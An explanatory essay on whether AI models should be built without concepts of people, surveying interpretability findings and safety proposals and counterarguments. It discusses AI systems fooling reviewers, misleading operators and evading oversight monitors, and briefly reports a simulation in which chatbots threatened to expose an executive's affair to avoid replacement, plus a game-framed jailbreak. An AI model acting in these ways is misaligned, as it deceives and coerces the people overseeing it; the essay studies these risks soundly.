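# Which Human Concepts AI Models Learn, and Whether Social Concepts Can Be Kept Out

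## What it means for a model to have a concept

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about friendship and many other things from human writing. Given a story in which a woman tells her oldest friend about an illness and asks her to keep it secret, a model can predict that the friend will do so, and that they will quarrel if she doesn't. Developers chose the text and designed the training procedure, but nobody wrote a definition of friendship into the model. The concept formed during training.

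Safety researchers disagree about whether powerful AI systems should have *social concepts*, which are concepts of people's minds, feelings or relationships, such as friendship, trust or embarrassment. The dispute is about what a model's *ontology*, the set of kinds of things it uses to represent the world, should include. A system that can represent trust can also exploit it, so some researchers have proposed systems that lack social concepts and are therefore poorly equipped to manipulate anyone. Others reply that safety depends on these concepts, or that they will form whatever developers do. Much of the dispute depends on what it means for a network to have a concept.

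### How a concept forms in training

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives the token that actually came next. The first and longest stage of training consists almost entirely of repeating this step on an enormous amount of text.

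A network can learn concepts such as friendship even though the training procedure does not specify them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that a network learns to tell two things apart when doing so improves its predictions. Its example is the Golden Gate Bridge, which is described in dozens of ways and in many languages. A network that connects all of these descriptions to one internal representation predicts the following words better than one that does not. A network does not learn a distinction that never improves its predictions. The distinction between friends and landlords does improve them. Across novels, letters and forum posts, what follows "she told her friend" differs from what follows "she told her landlord", and a network that tracks the difference makes smaller errors. Any attempt to keep the concept of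 friendship out therefore works against the training objective as long as the text is about people.

When a trained network processes a text, it works through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, the *activations*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token also has a *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the update at layer ℓ as

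$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, and *h′* is the stream after the attention step adds to it. The attention step (Attn) copies information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each token. The entry for "friend" starts out the same whether the sentence is about a friend request on a website or a friend of forty years. The two entries differ once attention adds information from the preceding words.

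A model's activations last only while it is running, but its disposition to produce them persists in its weights. Removing a concept therefore requires either changing the weights or intervening every time the model runs.

### Why friendship seldom has a neuron of its own

Researchers who inspect single neurons, the individual numbers in each list, usually find that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. In many cases, a *direction* is a better unit to study. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a property such as friendship can correspond to a direction φ in that space, which generally involves many neurons. The further the point lies along φ (formally, the larger the product φᵀ*h*), the more strongly the model represents friendship in that passage. Researchers call a property that a model represents in some such way a *feature*. One point can lie far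 along several directions, so a model reading about a friend's secret illness can represent friendship, illness and secrecy together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) offered an explanation of why single neurons respond to several unrelated features. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons. Only *d* directions can be exactly at right angles to each other in *d* dimensions, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. Packing in features this way is called *superposition*, and it makes them interfere with each other. If two features' directions are 85 degrees apart, strong activity in one also registers on the other at about 9 percent of its strength. The network can still work because few features are active at once (a passage about a sick friend rarely involves quantum physics), and its nonlinear steps can filter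 out small false readings.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that mixed neurons can arise even when a network has more neurons than it needs, so finding them does not prove superposition. Not every concept is a straight line in the space of activations; the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. A model may also represent a concept in more than one place. In the survey's example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may represent refusal elsewhere too. A developer trying to remove the concept of friendship therefore has no single part to delete, and deleting a direction may disturb neighbouring concepts or leave another copy of friendship behind.

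### Four things that "having" a concept can mean

Saying that a model has the concept of friendship may mean that an observer can read friendship from its activations, that the model uses the concept to produce its output, that it could rebuild the concept from other knowledge, or that it cares about friendship. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

The usual tool for finding a concept in a model is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property in the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns that a successful probe shows a correlation and leaves open whether the network uses the concept at all. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, as it judged statements true or false under instructions to deceive. The researchers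 split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, by how closely each aligned with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. This is one model on one narrow task, but it shows that a successful probe can rely largely on features that hardly affect the output.

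A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the model's count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations. So even if a probe found no trace of friendship, the model could still be using the concept.

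To show that a model uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene on it. One way is *steering*, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model runs. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. A feature that was only correlated with the bridge would not have had that effect.

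Rebuilding concerns what a model could come to represent, regardless of what it represents now. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by training GPT-3.5 further on statements of the distance between known cities and an unnamed city, labelled "City 50337". No single statement identified the city, but the model could afterwards say it was Paris and answer questions about its food. It did so unreliably, and smaller models did worse with complicated structures.

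Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured a related effect in chess. They trained models on games but never scored them on how to reply to a check. Such a model placed about half its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a normally trained model. Among the legal replies, however, the move it rated most likely was the one actually played 64 percent of the time, close to the normal model's 68 percent. When the researchers restored the missing training, the models acquired the skill with less than 1 percent of the data needed from scratch, or 3 to 7.5 percent counting the steps that restart the training program. An artificial rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one, so the models learned the real rule quickly because of what they already knew about chess,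 not simply because they were fast learners. As a model improved on everything else, its deficit in the withheld skill grew but took less training to correct.

Other results suggest that there are limits to what models can rebuild. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) found in *Nothing from Something* that models the size of GPT-2 could not arrive at the concept of zero unaided, though tens or hundreds of examples helped a great deal. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) suppressed models' knowledge of well-known algorithms and asked the models to reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half, and those they recovered tended to be simple. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by present standards, so the result about zero is weak evidence about today's largest systems. None of these experiments involved a social concept, so applying them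 to one requires an argument from analogy. Friendship is probably closer to the chess case than to zero, since promises, visits, gifts and grief would all be evidence of it.

What a system cares about depends on its goals. Del Rivo observes in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), that an agent's goals are specified in terms of its model of the world. A machine built to maximise the number of paperclips must have paperclips in its world model for its goal to refer to anything. Likewise, a system cannot care about friends without some concept of them. But it can have the concept without caring, just as a swindler may understand friendship very well and have no regard for it.

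A proposal to restrict a model's ontology has to claim that the model does not use the excluded concepts. A readable trace of friendship does not help the model manipulate anyone if nothing in the model depends on that trace. Claiming only that the model does not care about friendship is not enough, because the model, like the swindler, could exploit friendship without caring about it. Since the restriction must hold for as long as the system operates, the proposal also has to claim that the model could not rebuild the concepts, at least with whatever further training, information and time it will get. This second claim is much harder to support, because tests can sample what a model does now but are a weak guide to what it could work out later.

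### Choosing an ontology and locking it

Del Rivo's essay divides the problem into several questions. One is which ontology an agent has, meaning whether it represents the world as atoms, as everyday objects and people, or in several ways at once, as humans do. Another is how developers could give an agent an ontology they choose. Del Rivo's example is an ontology that includes only fundamental physics, so that the agent would find it harder to model human psychology and use that knowledge to manipulate people. A third question is whether developers can lock an ontology so that it doesn't change.

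The physics example is less secure than it looks. People are physical objects, so a complete physics covers them in principle. The obstacle is that predicting a conversation from particles would take a hopeless amount of computation, which is a reason to invent better concepts. Del Rivo says in the same essay that an advanced system may form new abstractions because they make its task easier. If social concepts are *natural abstractions*, ones that many different learners would form because of how the world is structured, then a physics-only system that has to deal with people would be under pressure to find them.

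Del Rivo wants to lock a system's concepts because a system with a safety property defined in terms of human beings might stop believing that human beings exist. This concern is separate from manipulation. But an agent that cannot form new concepts may be unable to update its beliefs properly, so locking could seriously limit learning.

Freezing a model's weights may not keep it from acquiring a concept either, because a prompt can change how the model arranges concepts it already has. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models in the prompt that the days of the week now ran in a scrambled order, then compared the arrangement of the days in the activations with both orders. In the largest Gemma model they tested, with 31 billion parameters, the match with the scrambled order was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the match with the ordinary week was about zero. When they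 replaced one day's activations with another's, the model gave the day that followed the second one in the scrambled order, so it was using the new arrangement. Some smaller models kept the normal week. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, had found the ordinary week harder to displace, but they taught the new structure through examples instead of stating a rule, and they measured a different part of the activations. Reordering seven familiar words is also much simpler than acquiring a concept like friendship. David and Fomin also got models to arrange meaningless tokens into a tree, which is closer to building a structure from nothing, but they leave open whether the model constructs the geometry afresh or adapts one it had stored.

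### Where a restriction acts and how much it covers

Developers can intervene in the training data, the training process or the finished model. *Data filtering* removes or masks chosen material, such as every chess game that contains a check. Developers can also keep the text but withhold the learning signal during training, as Marosi and Antal did by leaving replies to check in the training text but never scoring their models on them. In their chess models, filtering out whole games delayed the skill by 78 to 87 percent as much as withholding the signal to the same degree. A more drastic change to training is the concept bottleneck, which forces a network to compute its answer through a fixed list of concepts. Developers could leave friendship off the list, but Barez and colleagues report that accuracy suffers when the list is too limited, and that versions with extra capacity to recover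 the accuracy let unlisted information through.

Work to remove something from a finished model is called *unlearning*, a term that covers two different aims. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Deleting the effect of one exchange of letters between friends would be untraining. Friendship itself fits the category that *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls higher-order concepts, which arise from combinations of information across the training data, so a developer cannot list the documents that contain it.

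The other choice is how much to exclude. A narrow exclusion might cover only research on persuasion, such as sales manuals, studies of propaganda, and experiments on which appeals change minds. The model would still represent friends, secrets and hurt feelings. A broad exclusion would cover all concepts of people. In between, a developer might withhold information about the particular people who oversee the system, or try to prevent *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what others believe, want or feel. If the chess results carry over, narrow exclusions are easier to undo because the remaining training text helps the model fill the gap. Novels and advice columns, for example, contain a good deal about how people change each other's minds. A broad exclusion would remove that text too, but it would also remove most of what people have written, since even physics papers contain thanks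 to colleagues and arguments with rivals.

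## The case for building AI without concepts of people

Most plans for making very capable AI systems safe involve teaching them about people. Nobody can write human values down in full, so developers have the system learn them from what people say, do and approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave several reasons to be wary of this. Kumar was a researcher at DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They used the term *human model* for any part of a system that represents how people think, feel or behave, whether developers put it there to capture values or for another purpose. They argued that human models have serious drawbacks and that hardly anyone was trying to build safe general systems without them, but they did not claim that using human models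 is always a mistake.

The argument depends on a distinction between what people want on reflection and the procedures available for finding that out, such as asking a reviewer with limited time whether a plan looks good. A system can only learn from the procedures. Approval mostly matches what people really want, but a system that optimises hard for approval will find the cases where the two differ. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody makes it a target.

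### Approval as an independent check

Suppose engineers have built a general AI system and want it to design the mass transit network for a new city. They think it is safe but are not certain. They run it in a sandbox (a closed test environment) on data about an invented city, and then about some much stranger ones. The designs look reasonable, and the system supplies metrics and arguments in their favour. The engineers must now decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

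Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the answer depends heavily on whether the system models people. If it has learned about tracks, streets and travel times but nothing about reviewers, its main way to produce a design that reviewers like is to produce a good one. A system that can predict reviewers could instead find a design that will impress them whether or not the trains would run well. If such designs are easier to find than good ones, a powerful search will tend to find them.

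The point can be put as a calculation. Let *G* mean that a design is good and *L* that it looks good to the reviewers. The probability that an approved design is good is

$$P(G\mid L)=\frac{P(L\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(L\mid G)\,P(G)+P(L\mid \neg G)\,P(\neg G)}$$

Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90 percent chance of being good. If the system learns what impresses reviewers, and they start approving 80 percent of its bad designs, that chance falls to 53 percent, barely better than the 50 percent without any review. The reviewers are as careful as before, but the bad designs they now see are the ones they are worst at catching.

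Kumar and Garrabrant express this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The more information a system's outputs share with the reviewers' judgement, the less that judgement can serve as an independent audit. They compare this to an exam score, which is good evidence of what a student knows if the student studied the subject, but mostly evidence of skill at exams if the student studied only past papers.

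A system without human models can still develop hidden flaws. When a sandboxed system produces a visibly flawed design, engineers reject it and debug the system, and over many rounds they may select a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker than in a system with human models, because it acts only when engineers revise the system. A system that models its reviewers can exploit their blind spots every time it searches for a design.

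The transit example is favourable to Kumar and Garrabrant's case because reliability and travel time measure a network's quality without reference to anyone's opinion. Few of the things people want from AI can be measured this way. Even a transit network, as they admit, is for human passengers, so it is hard to specify the task without telling the system something about those passengers.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, examined the same idea for systems that answer questions. A model trained on people's ratings of its answers may learn to answer honestly, or it may learn to predict what the raters would say. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano asked whether withholding facts about people would make prediction hard enough that the model would answer honestly instead. He decided that it probably would not, because a model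 could learn how people think from the things they make, and how they see the world from the training answers. He was also uneasy about any safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system. A weaker form of the audit argument can still hold even if the system knows something about its reviewer, since the reviewer's judgement is more useful the less the system knows.

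### What a bug could do with knowledge of people

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that developers with a correct theory of safe AI might still implement it incorrectly, so every design near the intended one should be safe too. A faulty system will still act on what it knows, in ways nobody planned. If it knows a great deal about what people value, its errors can involve those values.

In their toy example, developers intend a system to do a limited job, but an error flips the sign of its objective and makes it pursue the reverse without limit. If the objective was human happiness, the system now aims at human misery. If the objective was about solving puzzles, the result may still be disastrous, but the system has no particular reason to make anyone suffer.

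*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) took this argument furthest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagined an AI built to maximise *V*, an exact description of everything humans value. Flipping a single sign would make it maximise −*V* instead, producing outcomes worse than human extinction. Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy term *W* to the AI's goals, under which the worst possible event is the appearance of a piece of paper bearing a certain meaningless string of characters. If its sign were flipped, the AI would then fill the universe with such paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. But an AI able to design its own successor would notice that the only thing likely to cause this event was *W* in its own goals, and would leave *W* out of the successor. Yudkowsky preferred that early systems never contain a full description of human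 values. People labelling outcomes for such a system could give death and fates worse than death the same label, so that the system has no record of which is which.

OpenAI had a small accident of this type while training GPT-2 to write text that human raters would score highly. A code change flipped the sign of the reward and of a term that kept the model's writing close to ordinary language. The model still wrote fluently, but training now rewarded the text that raters would score lowest. OpenAI had told its raters to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. If the reward had contained no information about what people find objectionable, reversing it could not have singled out that material.

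The episode supports the claim that reversing a goal based on human values is worse than reversing a meaningless one, but it involved a system whose *goal* encoded human reactions. A system could represent suffering in detail while its goal referred only to proteins, and flipping the sign of that goal would not make it seek suffering. The sign-flip argument is therefore mainly a reason not to build human values into an early system's objective, and a weaker reason to keep the system from knowing about people at all.

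Knowledge of people can help an AI system manipulate them. A system that has acquired a bad goal through some error may have reason to hide what it is doing, get past security measures or mislead its operators. This can happen without any hostility towards people, if a person controls something that stands in the system's way. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a good psychological model helps with all three behaviours, because it lets the system infer which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook.

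They also mention that an AI that cares about human values gives other actors something to threaten. Yudkowsky adds that an AI containing *V* would identify the worst outcome under *V* as the most effective threat against it. Anyone can threaten an agent that has goals, so this danger does not really depend on a bug. Making an AI indifferent to people would not remove the danger either, because such an AI might make threats of its own if it knew enough about people to make them work.

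Two further arguments concern the possibility that a model of a person could become too much like a person. First, if an AI predicts people by simulating them in enough detail, the simulations might be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulations "mind crime". Second, because people plan and pursue goals, a system built to predict them may come to contain a part that plans and pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human modelling increases this risk only slightly.

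### Telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people

The 2019 essay says that modelling people is close to manipulating them "in design space", but is rather vague about what kind of closeness it means. By 2021 Garrabrant had a more precise argument, which he considered a stronger reason to avoid human models than any in the essay. He argued that someone inspecting a system's internal workings would be unable to tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating them. He was not claiming that a system that models people is likely to drift into manipulating them.

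An assistant might predict how its user will react in order to explain a proof clearly, or in order to get a bad plan approved. In both cases it represents what the user believes and what would change the user's mind. Only the purpose differs, and that may be very hard to see in a network's activations. A system working only on physics doesn't need to represent anyone's beliefs, so an overseer who found such a representation would know that something was wrong without having to work out what the system intended.

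Garrabrant was pessimistic about oversight in general. Garrabrant thought that with perhaps twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system having superhuman thoughts about physics from one thinking about people, but saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people legitimately from one that models them in order to manipulate them. If so, AI systems should be forbidden from thinking about people at all, because violations of that rule would be easier to detect than manipulative modeling.

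Unlike the earlier arguments, Garrabrant's later argument depends on an overseer being able to detect when the system starts thinking about people. It would still have force if the system were capable of such thoughts, whereas the audit argument depends on the system being ignorant of its reviewers. The weak point of Garrabrant's argument is the detector, because probes can miss information that a model uses, as they did in the image models that counted objects. A detector that missed thoughts about people in the same way would give false reassurance.

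Human oversight can teach an AI system about people. In many safety plans, people judge how a system reasons as well as whether its answers are right. Garrabrant argued that this teaches the system about its judges even when the task is pure physics, and Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who was otherwise sceptical, largely accepted the point. Judging a system only by its results avoids much of this, but the system then has to discover how to reason, and it may settle on methods that people find alien and hard to check. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk was greater, but argued that it made sense to study both because they differ in kind and nearly all the effort had gone into plans that depend on models of people.

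The positive case for this approach combines three claims:

- Developers can build a powerful system that does science without modelling people.
- Such a system would be substantially safer than one that models people.
- It could do enough good to change how the development of AI turns out.

Garrabrant gave moderate probability to the claim that systems without human models are significantly easier to align with their developers' intentions, and a small but not negligible probability to the claim that they could "save the world." Garrabrant thought the chance that both claims are true was still high enough to deserve a lot of attention.

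Some existing programs support the claim that such systems can be built. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. A concept of friendship would be of little use for either task. But both programs are narrow, and Shah expected that learning how to reason from people would nearly always be easier than discovering it from scratch. Garrabrant offered only a deliberately crude example of how such systems could do enough good. In it, a science AI supplies the brain-scanning technology and computing power to run emulations of human thinkers, who then work on the remaining problems at leisure.

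The three claims have to be true of the same system, which is harder to defend than each claim separately. A Go program satisfies the first two but gives no support to the third. A system that can do more for the world probably needs more general reasoning, which makes it harder to keep concepts of people out of that reasoning.

### Designs that leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged practical difficulties. It is hard to say exactly what a system should do without relying on its understanding of what people mean. Even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever wrote them, and imitating human thought may be the best way to get good performance. They also thought that developers should either model people very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling people is a good idea, and so should decide early. They suggested, among other things, training systems in computer-generated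 virtual worlds, where models of people are much less likely to form than in training on human text and video.

Yudkowsky had already described a system of this general type in *Behaviorist genie*, an undated entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. A genie, in this sense, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. A behaviorist genie may understand material objects and technology extremely well, but its designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who described what people do without discussing their mental lives. The genie could presumably have crude expectations about human behaviour, such as that people use doors, without representing anyone's hopes or suspicions.

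The restriction covers more than human minds. Arbital lists several dangers it might reduce, including an AI deceiving or manipulating its programmers, committing mind crime, improving its own intelligence, and modelling hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. A genie that reasoned about a distant superintelligence in enough detail might, for instance, become vulnerable to threats from it. To cover all of these dangers, the designers would have to limit the genie's understanding of both itself and people.

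Yudkowsky outlined two ways to build such a genie. In the first, the genie detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and switches to one of the approved models. It must reliably detect when it is modelling a human or anything humans have partly affected, which on Earth is nearly everything. In the second, the genie runs on algorithms its designers understand, does not improve itself, and takes up a new subject only when human monitors approve it. Yudkowsky noted that such a genie might try to take up a new subject involving people every second, and the monitors would have to check every attempt.

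Commenting on the entry, Christiano doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. Christiano also found it hard to imagine methods of control that work well until the AI starts thinking about people and then fail. To Christiano, such a failure would suggest a deep flaw in the system that would cause trouble sooner or later anyway. This second objection is weaker against Garrabrant's later argument, in which the ban on thinking about people exists to make oversight possible, and overseers can treat a breach of the ban as a warning.

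In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a version much closer to ordinary machine learning, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internals, to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside those subjects. Hubinger hopes that a model without complex models of human behaviour would be far less able to deceive people. It might also be less likely to become an agent with its own goals, since modelling an agent such as a human may push a model towards acting like one.

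Hubinger did not think limiting the subject matter would be enough, because a model that never thinks about the outside world could still create another model that does. Developers would also have to prevent the system from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal, or ensure that any such search considers only the immediate task. Hubinger thought that protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring enormous economic benefits and cure major diseases. But STEM AI could not help make later systems safe, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. It might even make matters worse by producing technology that speeds up the construction of dangerous AI without matching progress in controlling it.

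The most recent proposal from this group of researchers is also the most cautious. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for a worldwide ban on training the most powerful systems, with one possible exception for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. These AIs would not be trained on internet text, and their training would stop before they could hold a conversation or make plans. Yudkowsky would have dropped the exception at once if it complicated the ban.

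MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) explains how developers might attempt this. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language, and developers would then train a new AI on the translation. They could not train it on the papers themselves, because papers mention the wider world and contain enough detail to reveal a good deal about their authors, and so about human psychology. MIRI's list of subjects likely to make an AI dangerous early includes human psychology and predicting individual people, but also programming, AI research, game theory and decision theory.

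Even MIRI, which is among those most sympathetic to the idea, expects the filtering only to delay the AI's learning about the wider world. It describes the facts of medicine as "shadows cast by a larger world", and expects that a system that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually start to infer that world. The delay is meant to give the project time in which it might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before the first warning signs appear, at which point it would have to stop. MIRI says it would trust only a handful of people to run such a project and would prefer that nobody tried.

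### Banning the study of human weakness

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, has a more immediate worry, that companies and governments will use chatbots to manipulate consumers and voters. His *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (November 2025) proposes "datarails", legal limits on what developers may include in training data. These would exclude research in behavioural economics and neuroscience, such as studies of framing (how the presentation of a choice affects what people choose), loss aversion, herd behaviour, anchoring, and how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Lawmakers could add other subjects later, such as research on child development.

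Skladany argues that controlling outputs is not enough. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. One hacker got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT by presenting the request as a game. Developers cannot anticipate every such trick, and subtle manipulation is hard to recognise even in plain view. Skladany thinks it is much simpler to check a dataset before training.

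To enforce the ban, the law could require AI companies to verify that they had left the material out, document how they did so and disclose a random sample of their training data. Government testers could try to make finished models produce banned content, and outside hackers could earn bounties for doing the same. Skladany also wants an international treaty, and expects foreign companies would comply with American rules to keep access to the American market. The law would exempt some medical and public health research, as well as educational tools that developers keep separate from other AI programs and the internet.

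Skladany concedes that an AI might learn about the same weaknesses from the way people communicate, but argues that this doesn't justify doing nothing. This concession weakens the proposal more than Skladany acknowledges. The article opens with a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which chatbots had access to an executive's emails, which revealed that the executive was about to replace the chatbot and hinted at an extramarital affair. The chatbots often threatened to expose the affair. To make that threat, a model needs to know that people keep affairs secret and fear exposure. It could learn this from many novels without any behavioural economics, so the proposed ban would not remove that knowledge.

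The tests would have a similar gap. A model that recites the findings on loss aversion has probably seen the banned research, but a model that can't recite them may still have learned, from advertisements and arguments, that people hate to lose what they have. A ban might make it harder for a user to get a well-tested technique from a chatbot by asking for it by name. That would help a little against the consumer manipulation that concerns Skladany, but it would do little against the danger that Kumar and Garrabrant describe.

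### How far the exclusion has to reach

The proposals differ greatly in how much they would remove, largely because they respond to different dangers.

| Proposal | What it would exclude | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI without human models (Kumar and Garrabrant) | Any model of how people think, feel or behave | Designs that fool reviewers; bugs that turn knowledge of people against them |
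| Behaviorist genie (Arbital) | Detailed models of any mind, possibly including the AI's own | Manipulation of programmers, mind crime, self-improvement |
| STEM AI (Hubinger) | Everything outside abstract science, engineering and mathematics | Deception, and the emergence of an agent with its own goals |
| Medical AI (MIRI) | Psychology, programming, AI research, game theory, decision theory, and traces of the authors of papers | An AI that reasons about outsiders who might shut it off |
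| Hiding information from a question-answerer (Christiano, who rejected it) | Facts about people and details of the training process | Answers that predict the rater's opinion instead of the truth |
| Datarails (Skladany) | Research in behavioural economics and neuroscience | Manipulation of consumers and voters |

Only the datarails would leave a model's concept of friendship intact, along with nearly everything else people have written. All the others would require developers to stop training on ordinary human text or find a way to stop a model from learning about people from it.

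Keeping out concepts of people may not be enough. An AI with no concept of a human being might still reason about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals. It could conclude that some agent was running the computer it was on, and act against that agent without learning that it was a person. MIRI would therefore keep out game theory and decision theory as well as psychology. Garrabrant agreed that reasoning about agents is dangerous, though less so than reasoning about people, but was unsure whether a very capable system could do without it. Solving a hard scientific problem involves deciding what to work on next and where to spend effort, which is something like reasoning about an agent. Garrabrant thought that many plans are doomed if every powerful problem-solver has to reason this way.

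## The case for keeping social concepts in the model

Shah criticised the 2019 essay when it appeared and debated Garrabrant about it in 2021. Shah agreed that a system that understands people is better able to manipulate them, but objected that a system that knows little about people also knows little about what they want. Shah also argued that developers can hardly correct the way a system reasons without teaching it about themselves. Other critics add that a system can't respect people's trust or consent if it can't represent either.

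### How many facts a useful system needs

An AI system could do a vast number of things before anyone tells it what to do. Shah measured the information needed to choose among them in bits, where each bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to organise a farewell dinner for a colleague, and the assistant has 1,024 possible plans. Ten yes-or-no facts about the user's wishes are enough to pick out one plan, if each fact rules out half of those left:

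$$1024 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = 1$$

An assistant that knows only seven of the facts is left with eight possible plans and no basis for choosing between them. Some facts are about money or time, such as a limit on the bill. Others are about people. The dinner has to be a surprise, two of the guests have fallen out, and the colleague would find a speech embarrassing. Developers could give a rule against speeches to an assistant with no concept of embarrassment, but the assistant would have no reason to avoid a slideshow of old photographs as well.

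Most real tasks involve far more than ten bits. Shah concluded that the most useful systems will be the ones that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly, and that any such system will understand people well enough to model them, even if nobody designed it to. Keeping the information out therefore limits what the system can do. Shah compared Siri, as it was in 2019, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

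The system also has to interpret the information correctly. Some safety researchers have proposed impact measures, which penalise a system for changing the world too much. Shah described a general preference for plans that change little as supplying a few useful bits of information, but worried that a penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would stop the system from doing anything. Shah had more hope for systems that infer what people want from the state they have left the world in, because such systems can distinguish good changes from bad ones. For instance, a house full of unbroken vases is evidence that its owners take care not to knock them over.

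However, a system can have information about someone's wishes without having a model of that person. AlphaGo Zero can use the rules of Go, which define exactly what counts as winning, without representing the people who invented the game. Shah allowed that tools with precise formal specifications might be an exception, but expected their usefulness to be limited. The information argument is therefore strongest for tasks that people can't fully specify in advance, like the dinner. Even there, a list of the user's ten wishes wouldn't show which lies the user would believe.

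A system that has to learn people's wishes from their behaviour needs information beyond that behaviour. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the game or may misjudge the odds. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* points out that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour, so behaviour alone can't determine both. In experiments Shah described on AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI risk, a system observed behaviour and inferred both a goal and a way of planning, with no prior assumptions about either. The two together reproduced the behaviour, but optimising for the inferred goal scored about zero on average, the same as a random goal would have scored in those tests.

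To do better, the system needs extra information about how people plan and where they go wrong. A manipulator would want the same information. So for systems that learn from behaviour, Shah is right that usefulness requires a model of people, and Kumar and Garrabrant have good reason to fear that model.

People's behaviour also shows only a small part of what they value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Paul de Font-Reaulx represents a person's values as a set of pairs, each made up of an outcome and how good or bad the person would judge it. The set includes outcomes the person has never thought about. An AI has evidence about only a few of these pairs and must predict the rest, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem. A theory of mind would help, because many values follow from others. For example, someone who wants to be at their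 daughter's wedding would care about a rail strike that could stop them getting there, even if they had never considered the possibility.

*Preferences and biases* suggests that if an AI already understands human concepts, developers may be able to convey what they want simply by referring to those concepts. For example, "Don't embarrass anyone" would rule out the speech, the slideshow and many other things the user hadn't thought of. If social concepts were removed from the model, developers would have to write out each prohibition by hand.

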